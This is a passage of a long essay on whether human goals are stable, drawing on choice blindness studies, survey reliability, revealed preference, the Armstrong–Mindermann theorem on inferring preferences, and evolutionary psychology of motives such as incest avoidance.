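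Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions, which matter more than preferences about faces. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated abstract principles, and half rated issues then in the Swedish news. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper peeled away and exposed the opposite of some statements beside the original ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor people's email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be allowed to.

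The experimenters asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. They left out ratings at the neutral midpoint, which a reversal doesn't change. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed opinion. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged that 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had marked in at least one case. The unnoticed reversals shifted answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale.

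These people did have some moral opinions. They spotted about half the reversals, though they often assumed they had misread, and they were more likely to spot one if they had agreed or disagreed strongly. They still missed almost a third of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at spotting reversals than anyone else.

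A completed form is also decent evidence of what the person who filled it in thinks. A man who sees "9" in his own handwriting beside a statement may reasonably assume that he had a reason for it and try to reconstruct it. The experimenter's presence probably matters too, since *Magic on the Menu* reports that the face experiment works better with a live experimenter than on a screen.

These studies also don't show how long an accepted reversal lasts. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes people coming to prefer the swapped-in option, but only within seconds of choosing. Hall and colleagues told their participants about the trick straight afterwards. They did establish that many people can give fluent, sincere reasons for an opinion they didn't express, so such reasons are weak evidence of how anyone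 came to hold a view.

### Opinions or coin flips?

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many Americans had no real opinions on the political issues in surveys. Panel members who answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960 often changed sides, and their answers were almost as consistent over four years as over two. Converse concluded that, on some issues at least, a minority held firm views while everyone else answered more or less at random. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that most people did have stable opinions, but that vague questions measured them badly.

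The two accounts are hard to tell apart because both can produce the same correlation between surveys. Suppose opinion is evenly split on a yes-or-no question. If 36% of people have a fixed view and the rest guess, the correlation between any two surveys is .36. It is also .36 if everyone has a fixed view but misreports it 20% of the time.

| People who give the same answer | 36% have a view, the rest guess | All have a view but misreport it 20% of the time |
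|---|---|---|
| In two surveys | 68% | 68% |
| In three surveys | 52% | 52% |
| In four surveys | 44% | 41% |

Three surveys, the number in Converse's panel, could not distinguish these two populations, and a fourth would help only slightly. Questions with more answer options can help, but which account a researcher chooses depends heavily on what they assume about error. Hatemi and Verhulst (2015), in *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits*, judge that Achen's view has the most empirical support. In their Australian samples, political attitudes were often more stable over ten years than the personality traits many researchers thought caused them.

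Achen's correction doesn't rule out that people construct their opinions when asked. In his model, "error" covers anything temporary, including an opinion that someone forms anew each time from whatever comes to mind. If the person usually leans one way, the corrected results will show a stable opinion, even though only the leaning lasts. The correction also doesn't explain away the preference reversals, because random error can't account for nearly all of them going in one direction.

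### Friends' reports and learned right answers

Asking other people about someone's values can help check whether the values that person states are more than a habit of answering. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* compared people's ratings of their own values with acquaintances' ratings of them over three years. The acquaintances' reports were no less stable than the self-reports. So other people seem to see something lasting, unless they are just sticking to a first impression or repeating what their friend has told them. But both reports can be stable and still disagree, for example if a woman says for years that she cares little about power while her colleagues consistently say the opposite.

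Some psychologists suspect that many values are truisms, which people absorb from those around them without needing arguments. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments that tried to change people's values, including several that tested this idea. Students rated benevolence and similar values higher after being asked to list reasons why those values were or weren't important to them. In another experiment, students saw an invented ranking of their peers' values and read an essay in favour of the top one. They then rated that value higher and the opposing ones lower. One would expect this if people partly report what they think others approve of.

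The effects were mostly small to medium, and only two of the studies followed people for weeks or months. In one set of experiments, a half-hour exercise about helping others raised ratings of self-transcendence by .53 standard deviations. A separate experiment with 58 students still found an effect of .43 after four weeks. In the other study, students imagined how they would feel if they lived up to each value. Their ratings rose at once, but after three months only those for protecting the environment, social justice and social order were still higher.

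The immediate effect of the half-hour exercise was about twice the average rise in universalism among Dutch adults over eleven years. Half an hour is unlikely to change people's values more than eleven years of life do, so much of that effect is probably a change in how people answer. Most participants were students, and failed attempts to change values may have gone unpublished. Whether such exercises have lasting effects is still unclear.

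### Comparing cultures and decades

Survey answers are harder to compare between countries or generations than within one group, because people judge themselves against those around them. For example, two women might each give a tenth of their income to relatives, but one lives where most people give a fifth and the other where most give nothing. Asked how generous they are to their families, the first may answer "not very" and the second "extremely".

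This *reference-group effect* can hide a real difference between two societies, since people in each rate themselves about average by local standards. It can also hide change over time. If everyone in a country gradually became more generous, the standard would rise with them and the average answer might not move. Researchers can instead ask how much people give, or have everyone rate the same fictional person to see how they use the scale. These methods work better for values that involve something countable than for values like independence.

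The other obstacle is that a question can change its meaning, as the American one about confidence in the executive branch did when a new president took office. Words such as "equality" and "obedience" may drift in the same way, only more slowly. Researchers describe the problem with a simple model:

answer = τ + λη + ε

Here η is the strength of the person's value, λ is how strongly the answer depends on it, τ is the answer someone would give if η were zero, and ε is noise. Suppose people in two countries have the same average η, but τ is half a point higher in one because the translation sounds more appealing. That country's average answer will be half a point higher even though its people care no more about the value.

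Researchers therefore check whether the same τ and λ fit both groups. To compare average personality scores from 1980 and 1990, Hatemi and Verhulst set the corresponding quantities equal for every item they asked in both years. If a word in one item had changed meaning, that item would fit the model badly. But if every item had become more appealing by the same amount, the researchers would mistake the change for a real rise in the trait and couldn't detect the error from the answers.

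### What an answer shows about its origin

Someone who keeps the same priorities when choosing, ranking and pricing options, and whose friends describe them the same way, very probably has a lasting disposition. These tests don't show where the disposition came from, because a learned, lifelong food taboo could pass them too.

XiXiDu can't treat evidence that people make up their answers as evidence that the answers reflect culture more than human nature. A student who asks to be paid 60 cents to hear a scream probably dislikes the sound because of how human hearing evolved. Money is a cultural invention, and the 50 cents the experimenter mentioned influenced the exact figure, but even the tendency to stay close to the first number may have evolved.

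However, one experiment in Russo and colleagues' review supports XiXiDu's argument. Participants who read that a value such as helpfulness or ambition was part of human nature rated it as more important than those who read that it was a product of society. A reader of evolutionary psychology who says they want to keep the desires evolution gave them may therefore value those desires more because they have read that such desires are natural. Their answer would then partly reflect their reading, even if the desires did come from evolution.

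## Can stable goals be proved from what people do?

Economists have long avoided the trouble with stated preferences by studying what people buy instead of what they say. If a woman buys one basket of fruit when she could have had another for the same money or less, economists infer that she likes the first at least as much. They call this *revealed preference*. The method needs only a record of prices and purchases. Such records can cover decades, so they seem a promising place to look for proof that someone's goals are stable.

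### Choices that fit together

Some sets of purchases can't come from a single fixed set of preferences. Suppose a shopper spends $9 on fruit in each of two weeks.

| | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | What she buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 1 orange | $6 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 4 oranges | $6 |

In week 1 she could have bought the orange-heavy basket and spent the remaining $3 on more fruit, but she chose the apple-heavy one. In week 2 she did the reverse. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no single ranking of baskets fits both choices.

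Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, describe the general condition that she violates. If someone's purchases show that they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they must not also buy C when A would have cost strictly less. The same applies to longer chains. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a list of purchases meets this condition, there is a *utility function*, a rule that gives every basket a score, under which no basket the person could afford scored higher than the one they bought.

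Afriat's theorem needs the assumption that people always want more of something. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without it, any purchases could come from a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets.

A shopper may fail the test because she stopped liking apples between the two weeks or because she shopped carelessly, so a failure doesn't show that her goals changed. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, explains that economists can only test for stable tastes and rationality together, because a test of either one has to assume the other.

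Passing the test also proves little. Suppose apples always cost $2 and oranges $1. At 25 the shopper spends $9 on four apples and an orange, and at 45, with ten times as much to spend, she buys 90 oranges. She may have come to hate apples. But she couldn't have afforded 90 oranges at 25, so her two purchases don't form a cycle, and one unchanging utility function fits both. Jacobs reports that studies of real consumption over long periods rarely found violations, but incomes mostly rose during those periods, which left few opportunities for violations. Laboratory experiments that avoided this problem found many.

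Even consistent purchases usually fit many different rankings. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) notes that if the purchases don't place either of two baskets above the other, directly or through a chain of comparisons, some of the preferences that fit will rank the first basket higher and others the second.

### Old goals and new means

Suppose someone offers you one of two lottery tickets, and you don't care which until you learn that the left one has won. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) call your new preference for the left ticket *derived*, because it rests on a belief and on a more *fundamental* preference for winning, which hasn't changed. Their distinction is close to the one between instrumental and terminal goals.

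We can easily tell a similar story about almost any change in what a person wants. A girl who dreams of being a firefighter grows up to be a tax accountant. Perhaps her goals changed, or perhaps she always wanted a secure, respected job and learned which jobs are like that.

The Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, recommended telling this kind of story about all lasting or widespread behaviour. They proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, much like the Rocky Mountains, which are there every year and look the same to everyone. On their theory, people don't want the goods they buy for their own sake. They combine those goods with time and skill to produce the things they do want, such as enjoyment or prestige:

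Z = f(goods, time, skill)

The taste for Z never changes, but the cost of producing it does.

Suppose an hour of a woman's time is worth $12, and an hour of Mozart gives her one unit of enjoyment when she is a beginner. After a few years she hears more in the music and gets three units an hour, so the cost of a unit has fallen from $12 to $4. She now "buys" more enjoyment of music, although her taste for it has not changed.

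Heroin works the other way, because each dose makes later doses less effective. Someone who at first gets ten units of euphoria from one dose may later get only four. If they care a lot about euphoria, they may take two doses and get eight units. Their heroin use doubles while their euphoria falls, again with no change in taste.

Stigler and Becker treated fashion as a competition for social distinction, which people always want. Clothes that bring distinction this year stop doing so once everyone has them. They argued that advertising changes what people believe a product will do for them, and so changes the price they think they are paying for prestige or health.

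### When is this an explanation?

Stigler and Becker conceded that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and asked readers to judge it by its results. The thesis leads to some predictions that could prove false. When a country's economy changes permanently, the old should change their ways less than the young, because they have fewer years left to profit from new skills. Fashion should matter most for cheap things that other people can see, so it should affect clothes more than car pistons.

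Among the critics Jacobs surveys, Tyler Cowen saw little difference between saying that listening changes how well music relaxes people and saying that it changes their taste for music. Joel Sobel objected that an economist who uses the method can freely choose how much skill people have, how they turn goods into satisfactions, and even what those satisfactions are. Jacobs concludes that this makes the approach, in its pure form, practically irrefutable. In 1981 Frans Spinnewyn showed that models in which people foresee how their consumption will change their tastes can be rewritten as models with fixed tastes by redefining prices and wealth. At least for models of this kind, then, whether tastes change depends on how prices and wealth are defined.

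Critics also pointed to addicts who check into rehabilitation clinics, which is hard to explain if they are getting what they want. Gary Becker replied that they may have taken a reasonable risk when they started, without knowing how addictive the drug would be for them, and been unlucky. This is possible, but a theory that fits both taking heroin and paying to be kept from it rules out few kinds of behaviour.

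Economists who say that tastes change have the same problem. In an earlier paper, Becker and Robert Michael complained that a theory in which tastes can change at any time can explain any behavior after the fact but can't predict it.

Suppose XiXiDu's forager leaves his band, goes to university and becomes a mathematician, and someone claims that he wanted status all along. If so, his interest in mathematics is derived, and it should disappear if he stops believing that mathematics brings status, just as your interest in the left ticket would disappear if you learned that the draw had been cancelled. He should drop a problem when a rival publishes the answer first, and he shouldn't spend his evenings on proofs that nobody will ever see. The claim is a real explanation if its defender commits to predictions like these in advance.

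Now suppose he does spend his evenings on such proofs. The defender could give up the claim or say that the man wants status in his own eyes. The second answer saves the claim by removing the only thing that distinguished wanting status from wanting to do mathematics.

A similar argument appears in the comments on *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. XiXiDu described someone who tends to cooperate until they study game theory and decide to betray others for a larger payoff, and asked whether learning had served this person's goal or deleted it. One reader answered that game theory can only change someone's mind by showing them a better way to get what they already want, or by confusing them. If every apparent new goal is either a better means to an old one or a confusion, no one could find a case of learning changing a goal.

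*Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) traces a respectable argument for this back to Aristotle and Hume. It holds that learning differs from a change caused by a blow to the head because the learner corrects something by some measure of success. A person who learns a new goal must therefore have judged it by a further standard, and that standard was their real final goal. Petersen takes an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines a machine whose goal is to realise whatever values he has written down and sealed in an envelope. The machine may first guess that he wrote "happiness" and later "justice". Its behaviour would change completely, but its goal would still be to realise the values in the envelope.

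We can always say that a person has an envelope too, for example by saying that they want "a good life" and keep revising their idea of what that is. The goal is then stable, but only because it specifies almost nothing. To predict anything the person does, an observer would still have to know what they currently believe is in the envelope.

### A dieter at a party

Even the test for the mathematician assumes that he pursues his goals competently. If he keeps writing proofs that nobody sees, he may still want only status and be going about it badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows the extent of this problem. It was written for researchers who want AI systems to work out what people want by watching them, but its main result applies to any observer.

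They divide the source of a person's behaviour into two parts. The *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a score for how much the person wants it. The *planner*, p, turns those scores into actions, and it contains all the person's good sense, biases and bad habits. Together they produce the *policy*, π, which is what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π

The observer sees only the behaviour, π. The theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour, which proves the theorem.

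A woman on a diet might walk past cake shops but eat cake at parties. The table gives four accounts of her, with a score for each thing she could do.

| Account | Eat cake at the party | Decline it | Buy cake in a shop | Walk past | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants party cake and acts well | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest score |
| She wants to avoid party cake and acts perversely | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the lowest score |
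| She wants nothing and acts from habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores the scores |
| She wants to avoid all cake but gives in to temptation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest score, unless cake is within reach |

On all four accounts she eats at the party and walks past the shop, so her behaviour doesn't favour the last account, though most people would choose it. More observation won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies even to an observer who already knows what she would do in every possible situation. If she asks her host to hide the cake, for example, a defender of the first account can add that she also wants the host to hide it.

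A description of her situation can include her age and everything that has happened to her, so the theorem also applies to whole lives. Suppose she gives up the diet at 40. She may have stopped caring about her weight, or she may care as much as ever and have less willpower. Both accounts fit everything she does before and after. So even a complete record of behaviour can't prove on its own that a person's goals are stable, or that they changed. XiXiDu, who demanded proof of stability, could not have proved from behaviour alone that a forager who became a mathematician had new goals.

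How best to help her depends on which account is right. Her friend should bring cake if the first is right and hide it if the last is. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, gave a more worrying pair of examples. An AI might infer that people drink coffee by mistake and would rather not. It might equally infer that people want heroin, because those who try it act as if they want more, and that everyone else is making a mistake by not trying it.

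### Why not choose the simplest account?

When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, a principle called Occam's razor. The same post gives the example of a theory that invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations predict. No experiment could distinguish this theory from general relativity, so the angels add nothing and physicists leave them out.

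Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle picks the wrong accounts of people. They measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone with a full account of the dieter can work out her behaviour by running the planner on the reward function. So no account can be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour.
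2. The first three accounts in the table need only that description and a few extra lines, such as "score 1 for whatever she does, then take the highest score". They are therefore about as short as an account can be.
3. The sensible account needs more information. It has to specify how strongly cake tempts her compared with biscuits, and which of her lapses are mistakes and which are treats she really wanted.

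The phrase "wants to be thin but is easily tempted" sums up much of what she does, but that gives the sensible account no advantage over the silly ones. If the phrase makes her behaviour quicker to describe, we can also use it in the shortest description of her behaviour, which makes the silly accounts shorter by the same amount.

The third step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. In support, they note that people disagree about what is rational and that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple formula for what people want. In their reports on *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), referees for the machine-learning conference NIPS disagreed about how well the paper made its case. One objected that it made strong claims without any experiments on people. Another thought the assumption behind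 the third step hadn't been justified, but found it convincing after reading Armstrong and Mindermann's reply.

Preferring the simplest explanation would fail even without that step. If every score is reversed, and so is the way the person uses the scores, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. So the opposite of the sensible account is about as simple. In it, the dieter longs for cake everywhere, chooses badly in shops and gets what she wants at parties by accident.

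### Can other evidence settle it?

People still work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Nobody who watches the dieter thinks she is trying to avoid party cake and failing out of perversity. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that no one could have learned them from observation alone.

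Fairly modest assumptions rule out many accounts of what people want. For example, if people usually get what they want when the choice is easy and the result is immediate, the perverse account is wrong. It is harder to tell whether the dieter wants cake at the party or gives in to temptation, because that depends on whether her wishes that morning count for more than her wishes at the table. The same problem arises when a person with hyperbolic discounting takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow. An observer can call this a mistake by someone who wants the most money, or the right choice by someone who wants money now.

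People also disagree about assumptions like these. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Whether someone's goals seem to have stayed the same may therefore depend partly on the observer's culture. This gives some support to XiXiDu's point about culture, though it concerns the observer rather than the person observed.

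Evidence from the brain could in principle do more, because the theorem is only about behaviour. Strohmaier and Messerli regard preferences as mental states that cause choices, so two people could behave identically and still want different things. On this view, there is a fact about whether the dieter eats from habit or because she wants cake, and neuroscientists might find it by examining how her brain produces the action. But they would first have to know which brain activity is wanting. To look for activity that appears whenever people want something, they would already need to know when people want things, and that requires a normative assumption. Petersen sees a similar difficulty in machines, where even full access to a system's internal state is not usually enough to tell what it values.

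The assumption would at least be easier to defend in simple cases. Almost everyone agrees that a person who has gone a day without water wants to drink. Neuroscientists could start there and then apply what they learn to the case of cake. Applying it to a value such as fairness would be a much bigger step. They would also need comparable measurements of the same person years apart to show that the value had lasted.

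Computer scientists have tried to make the problem manageable by choosing their assumptions explicitly. Armstrong and Mindermann describe several attempts:

- If people always act optimally, watching them in enough different environments reveals their reward function, apart from its scale and zero point. The dieter shows what is wrong with that assumption.
- Many methods assume that people make random mistakes, and fewer of them when more is at stake. This fits a good deal of behaviour, but if the dieter eats cake at every party, the method will conclude that she wants it.
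- Other researchers build in a particular bias, such as hyperbolic discounting, and estimate its strength and the person's preferences together.
- One later method starts by assuming random mistakes and then adjusts the planner to fit the systematic errors in the data.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last of these a promising first try. It still needs assumptions, though weaker ones than the others need. The theorem is a logical result, so no future method can overcome it using behaviour alone.

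One of the NIPS referees gave a more practical defence: existing methods perform well enough, even though they don't guarantee finding the true reward function. That may be all a programmer needs, but it doesn't help much in the dispute about human goals, where the question is which account is true.

### A fixed rule from circumstances to wants

Someone who believes in stable goals could instead build on the reply that one reader gave to XiXiDu's hunter example, and claim that the stable thing is a rule. On this view, a person wants one thing in a foraging band and another in a mathematics department, but the rule that leads from each setting to each set of wants never changes:

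wants = F(circumstances)

Jacobs shows why this is too easy if nothing limits F. When a person's wants change, we can look for something else that changed at the same time and add it to the circumstances. If we find nothing, we can assume that something unobserved changed. Eventually the circumstances include the person's whole life up to that moment. No two moments then have the same circumstances, so the rule can never give two different answers for the same case, and no evidence can count against it.

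The rule can be refuted only if its defender fixes a short list of circumstances in advance. Economists who study habits have tried this with models in which a person's enjoyment of something today depends on how much they have today and on a *habit stock*, a sum of past consumption that gives less weight to the more distant past. If the weight halves each day, someone who drank four cups of coffee yesterday and two the day before has a habit stock of 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 2, or 2.5 cups. Data can contradict a rule this specific. Jacobs reports that many studies of household spending found strong habit effects, while others found none.

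The settled dispositions model is another narrow rule. Kiley and Vaisey found lasting shifts in people's answers about gay rights, which is evidence against it.

For larger goals, the best test would be to put people back in their old circumstances. Suppose a woman leaves her village at 20, comes to want a career in the city and returns at 40. If her wants depend only on her present surroundings, her old wants should come back. If they don't, a defender of the rule can reasonably add that city life changes people permanently, but only if they then predict how it will change the next person who leaves. Adding a new circumstance after every failure would make the rule impossible to refute again.

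The story about the forager and the mathematician suggests a testable rule, that people want whatever earns respect from those around them. The man with the lifelong pork taboo is a counterexample if his neighbours think less of him for it. A defender could say that he still wants his parents' respect. That is also testable, because his refusal should then weaken after they die. If he still refuses pork long after their deaths, the rule does not hold for him.

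## What did evolution build into human motivation?

A person's behaviour is consistent with many accounts of what they want. Evolutionary psychologists add evidence about the problems that human ancestors had to solve to survive and raise children. They also offer the narrower idea of human nature that the first reader in the 2011 thread needed. In *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, Tooby and Cosmides (2015) define human nature as the set of evolved adaptations that all humans share. An *adaptation* is a trait that spread because it solved a recurring problem and so helped its bearers or their relatives leave more descendants. By this definition, disgust at rotten meat is probably part of human nature, but a love of jazz isn't, although it relies on evolved hearing.

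### Why a motive spread and what a person wants

For most of human history sugar was scarce. People who liked sweet things ate more fruit and honey, survived more lean seasons and had more children, who inherited the liking. But a boy who takes a biscuit wants it because it tastes good, not because he is trying to store energy or have descendants.

The 2007 Yudkowsky essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, titled after an earlier remark by Tooby and Cosmides, distinguishes how taste buds evolved from what they do in the body, which is to make people want more of foods like the one they just ate. Today this taste may lead to obesity and fewer children, although it spread because it once had the opposite effect. The LessWrong reference page *adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds tracked reproductive success, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would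 begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

Parental love works the same way. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives tends to spread when

r × b > c

Here c is the number of children the helper gives up, b is the number of extra children the relative has as a result, and r measures how closely the two are related. The value of r is 1/2 for a child or full sibling and 1/8 for a first cousin. A gene that led a woman to give up one child so that her brother could raise three more would spread, because 1/2 × 3 is more than 1. It would not spread if she did the same for a first cousin, because 1/8 × 3 is only 3/8.

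A mother comforting her crying baby doesn't calculate how it will help her genes spread. The baby's safety is a terminal goal for her, meaning she wants it for its own sake, even though parental love spread because it helped her ancestors reproduce. Adoptive parents love their children too. People who conclude that parents "really" care about their genes are confusing why parental love evolved with what parents want. Yudkowsky's *Evolutionary Psychology* similarly points out that an angry man who has just been punched in the nose isn't subconsciously trying to have children.

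Researchers can test whether a want evolved or was worked out from present circumstances, because a want of the second kind should change when the circumstances do. In 1989 Charles Crawford and colleagues asked Canadian adults how much grief parents would feel at the death of children of various ages. They compared the answers with *reproductive value*, the number of children a person of each age can still expect to have. Many hunter-gatherer infants die young, so a teenager's reproductive value is much higher than a newborn's, while in Canada the gap is small. The answers correlated .64 with the Canadian figures and .92 with figures for the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people of southern Africa. This suggests that parents' grief is fitted to ancestral conditions. However, the participants only imagined the deaths, and they may instead have thought it worse to lose a child one has known for longer.

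### Why people don't aim at reproductive success

Someone who cared only about leaving descendants would never use contraception and would give up sweets as soon as they became harmful. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asks why evolution didn't produce people like that. Part of the answer is that they would have needed to know which behaviors lead to descendants, and nobody had the concept of natural selection until the nineteenth century. A forager who wanted only descendants, but didn't know what led to them, would have had no reason to prefer sleep to wakefulness or friends to enemies.

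Human motivation also reflects the order in which abilities evolved. Animals were learning from rewards long before any of them could reason about the distant future. A fox can't foresee that eating fat in autumn will help it have cubs in spring, but fat can taste good to it now. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. Selection works by small changes to existing bodies, so it couldn't replace these many rewards with a single goal. Yudkowsky uses the phrase "a thousand shards of desire" for the separate motives that remained.

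Tooby and Cosmides add that ancestral problems had too little in common for one method to solve them all. For example, knowing how to pick a berry worth eating doesn't help someone judge whom to trust. They conclude that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, with built-in concepts such as food, kin, cheater and predator, and perhaps thousands of others.

Researchers disagree about how many psychological mechanisms evolution built. The philosopher David Buller, a critic of evolutionary psychology, describes the field as committed to "hundreds or thousands" of genetically specified mechanisms. Many psychologists think that a few drives and some powerful general learning could produce much of the same behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* lists human behavioural ecology among the alternatives to the field. Human behavioural ecologists mostly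 leave the mechanisms aside and ask whether people's behaviour helps them reproduce where they now live. This approach works fairly well for foragers deciding what to hunt, but it is harder to apply to rich countries, where couples who could afford six children often have one. Small families are less puzzling if people want sex, comfort, status and the welfare of the children they have, but not descendants as such.

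### Drives, easy lessons and social emotions

Natural selection can shape a want directly, as it did with thirst. When sensors in the brain detect that the blood is too salty, the person has an unpleasant feeling and their attention turns to water. Drinking relieves the feeling within minutes, before most of the water has reached the blood. But the person still has to learn where the water is. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a similar example in which the author's hunger came from evolution, but the author worked out how to open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese.

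Other wants and fears depend on learning, but people and animals learn some of them more easily than others. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweetened water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded. Rats that then became ill avoided the taste, and rats that received a shock avoided the light and noise. In the 1980s Michael Cook and Susan Mineka edited film of a terrified monkey so that it seemed to be afraid of either a toy snake or some flowers. Monkeys that had never seen a snake learned from the films to fear snakes but not flowers.

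Tooby and Cosmides argue that people learn much of their culture through evolved mechanisms. In their example, a "fear-of-snakes culture," people learn how strongly to fear snakes from those around them, through a mechanism that evolved to deal with snakes. If they are right, a fear of snakes is both learned and evolved, like a child's language.

*Social emotions* motivate people to deal with each other in particular ways. *The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions*, a chapter by Tooby and Cosmides, includes anger, jealousy, parental love and friendship among the topics that researchers have analysed as products of selection. Their account of anger, which they developed with Aaron Sell, starts from how much weight one person gives to another's welfare. Suppose a flatmate takes a benefit B for himself, at a cost C to you, whenever

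B > w × C

where w is the weight he gives to your welfare. If he ruins your $50 coat to save himself a $10 taxi fare, w must be below 0.2. Your anger threatens him with retaliation or the loss of your help, and this gives him a reason to raise w. The theory therefore predicts that the same ruined coat should make you less angry if he had used it to put out a fire.

It also predicts that people who can do more damage should get angry more easily. In 2009 Sell, Tooby and Cosmides found that physically stronger men reported more anger and more success in conflicts. But these men may simply have learned as boys that anger works for them. Whatever produced the emotion, you are angry when you see the coat because you think he treated you badly, not because you are calculating w.

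### Incest avoidance

Sexual avoidance between brothers and sisters is one of the best-studied candidates for an evolved motive, partly because its benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose a woman carries one copy of a gene that kills any child with two copies. Each of her children has a 1 in 2 chance of inheriting it, and each carrier has a 1 in 2 chance of passing it on. If her son and daughter have a child together, the child's risk of dying from the gene is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. If the son instead has a child with an unrelated woman, and 1 in 100 people carry the gene, the risk is 1 in 800.

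People can't see each other's genes, so they need another cue to recognize close relatives. In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together in early childhood lose sexual interest in each other. If so, unrelated children who grow up together should avoid each other as partners even if no one forbids the match, which a learned rule against incest doesn't predict.

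Israeli kibbutzim, or collective farms, provided a test because they raised unrelated children of about the same age together in small groups. In 1971 Joseph Shepher published a study of 2,769 marriages among people who had grown up in kibbutzim. By his later count, only 14 were between members of the same group, and none of these couples had spent all of their first six years together.

It isn't clear how surprising the total is. If each person had eight members of the opposite sex in their group and chose at random from 2,000 possible partners, about 11 of the 2,769 marriages would fall within groups by chance. The eight and the 2,000 are invented figures. People usually marry someone they have met, so the number expected by chance is probably higher, but young Israelis also leave at 18 for military service, where they meet many new people, and that could lower it. In 2009 Eran Shor and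 Dalit Simchai reported interviews with 60 people from kibbutzim. Many remembered being attracted to members of their group, and hardly any described aversion. Shor and Simchai suggested that pressure to keep the group united had discouraged members from forming couples.

The evidence from Taiwan is stronger because families there pushed for the marriages. Poor families often adopted a baby girl, raised her with their son and married the two when they grew up, which was much cheaper than an ordinary wedding. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf studied records of some 14,000 women from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. These marriages ended in divorce about three times as often as ordinary ones, and couples who had been together from very early childhood had up to 40% fewer children.

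Critics replied that adopted girls had low status and that their new families often treated them badly, which could ruin a marriage even if evolution played no part. Wolf answered by comparing adopted girls with each other. Those who married someone outside the household had about as many children as other women, and marriages to the adoptive brother went worse the earlier the girl had arrived. A girl who arrived as a baby also had more years to resent the family, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but resentment wouldn't explain why the first three years seem to matter most.

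Laws against incest do not rule out an evolved aversion to it. The anthropologist James Frazer objected that nobody would need a law against something people already find repulsive, but most societies also condemn eating the dead, which few people are tempted to do. Evidence from Roman Egypt is harder to reconcile with such an aversion. Census returns suggest that roughly a sixth of marriages there were between brothers and sisters, though some historians think many of the husbands were adopted sons-in-law. If they were not, any evolved aversion must be weak enough for custom to override.

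### Moral rules in 60 societies, then 256

Fairness and loyalty are closer than incest avoidance to the values that surveys measure. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. It predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour:

- helping relatives
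- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed goods fairly
- respecting what others already possess

The researchers read what ethnographers had written about the ethics of 60 societies, which a standard anthropological archive had chosen to be as unconnected as possible. They found 962 cases in which a passage described one of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad, and in 961 of them the behaviour was described as good. The exception came from the Chuuk islands in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a show of dominance. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies, and no region had noticeably more of them than another.

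Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work to another 196 societies in *Moral Universals* (2024), for a total of 256. They used a program to count words associated with each of the seven values in passages about these societies. They again found most of the values in most societies, with small differences between regions and ways of making a living.

Readers in the earlier study judged whether people approved of a behaviour, while the program in the later one counted words, which can't easily distinguish a passage that praises brave men from one about a village that doesn't value them. Both studies relied on the words of ethnographers, most of whom were outsiders. Both also searched for seven values chosen in advance, so they can't show how much of morality concerns other things, such as food taboos or ritual purity. Even so, 961 out of 962 is hard to dismiss. If societies could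 equally well approve or disapprove of returning favours, there should have been many more exceptions.

### Do babies prefer helpers?

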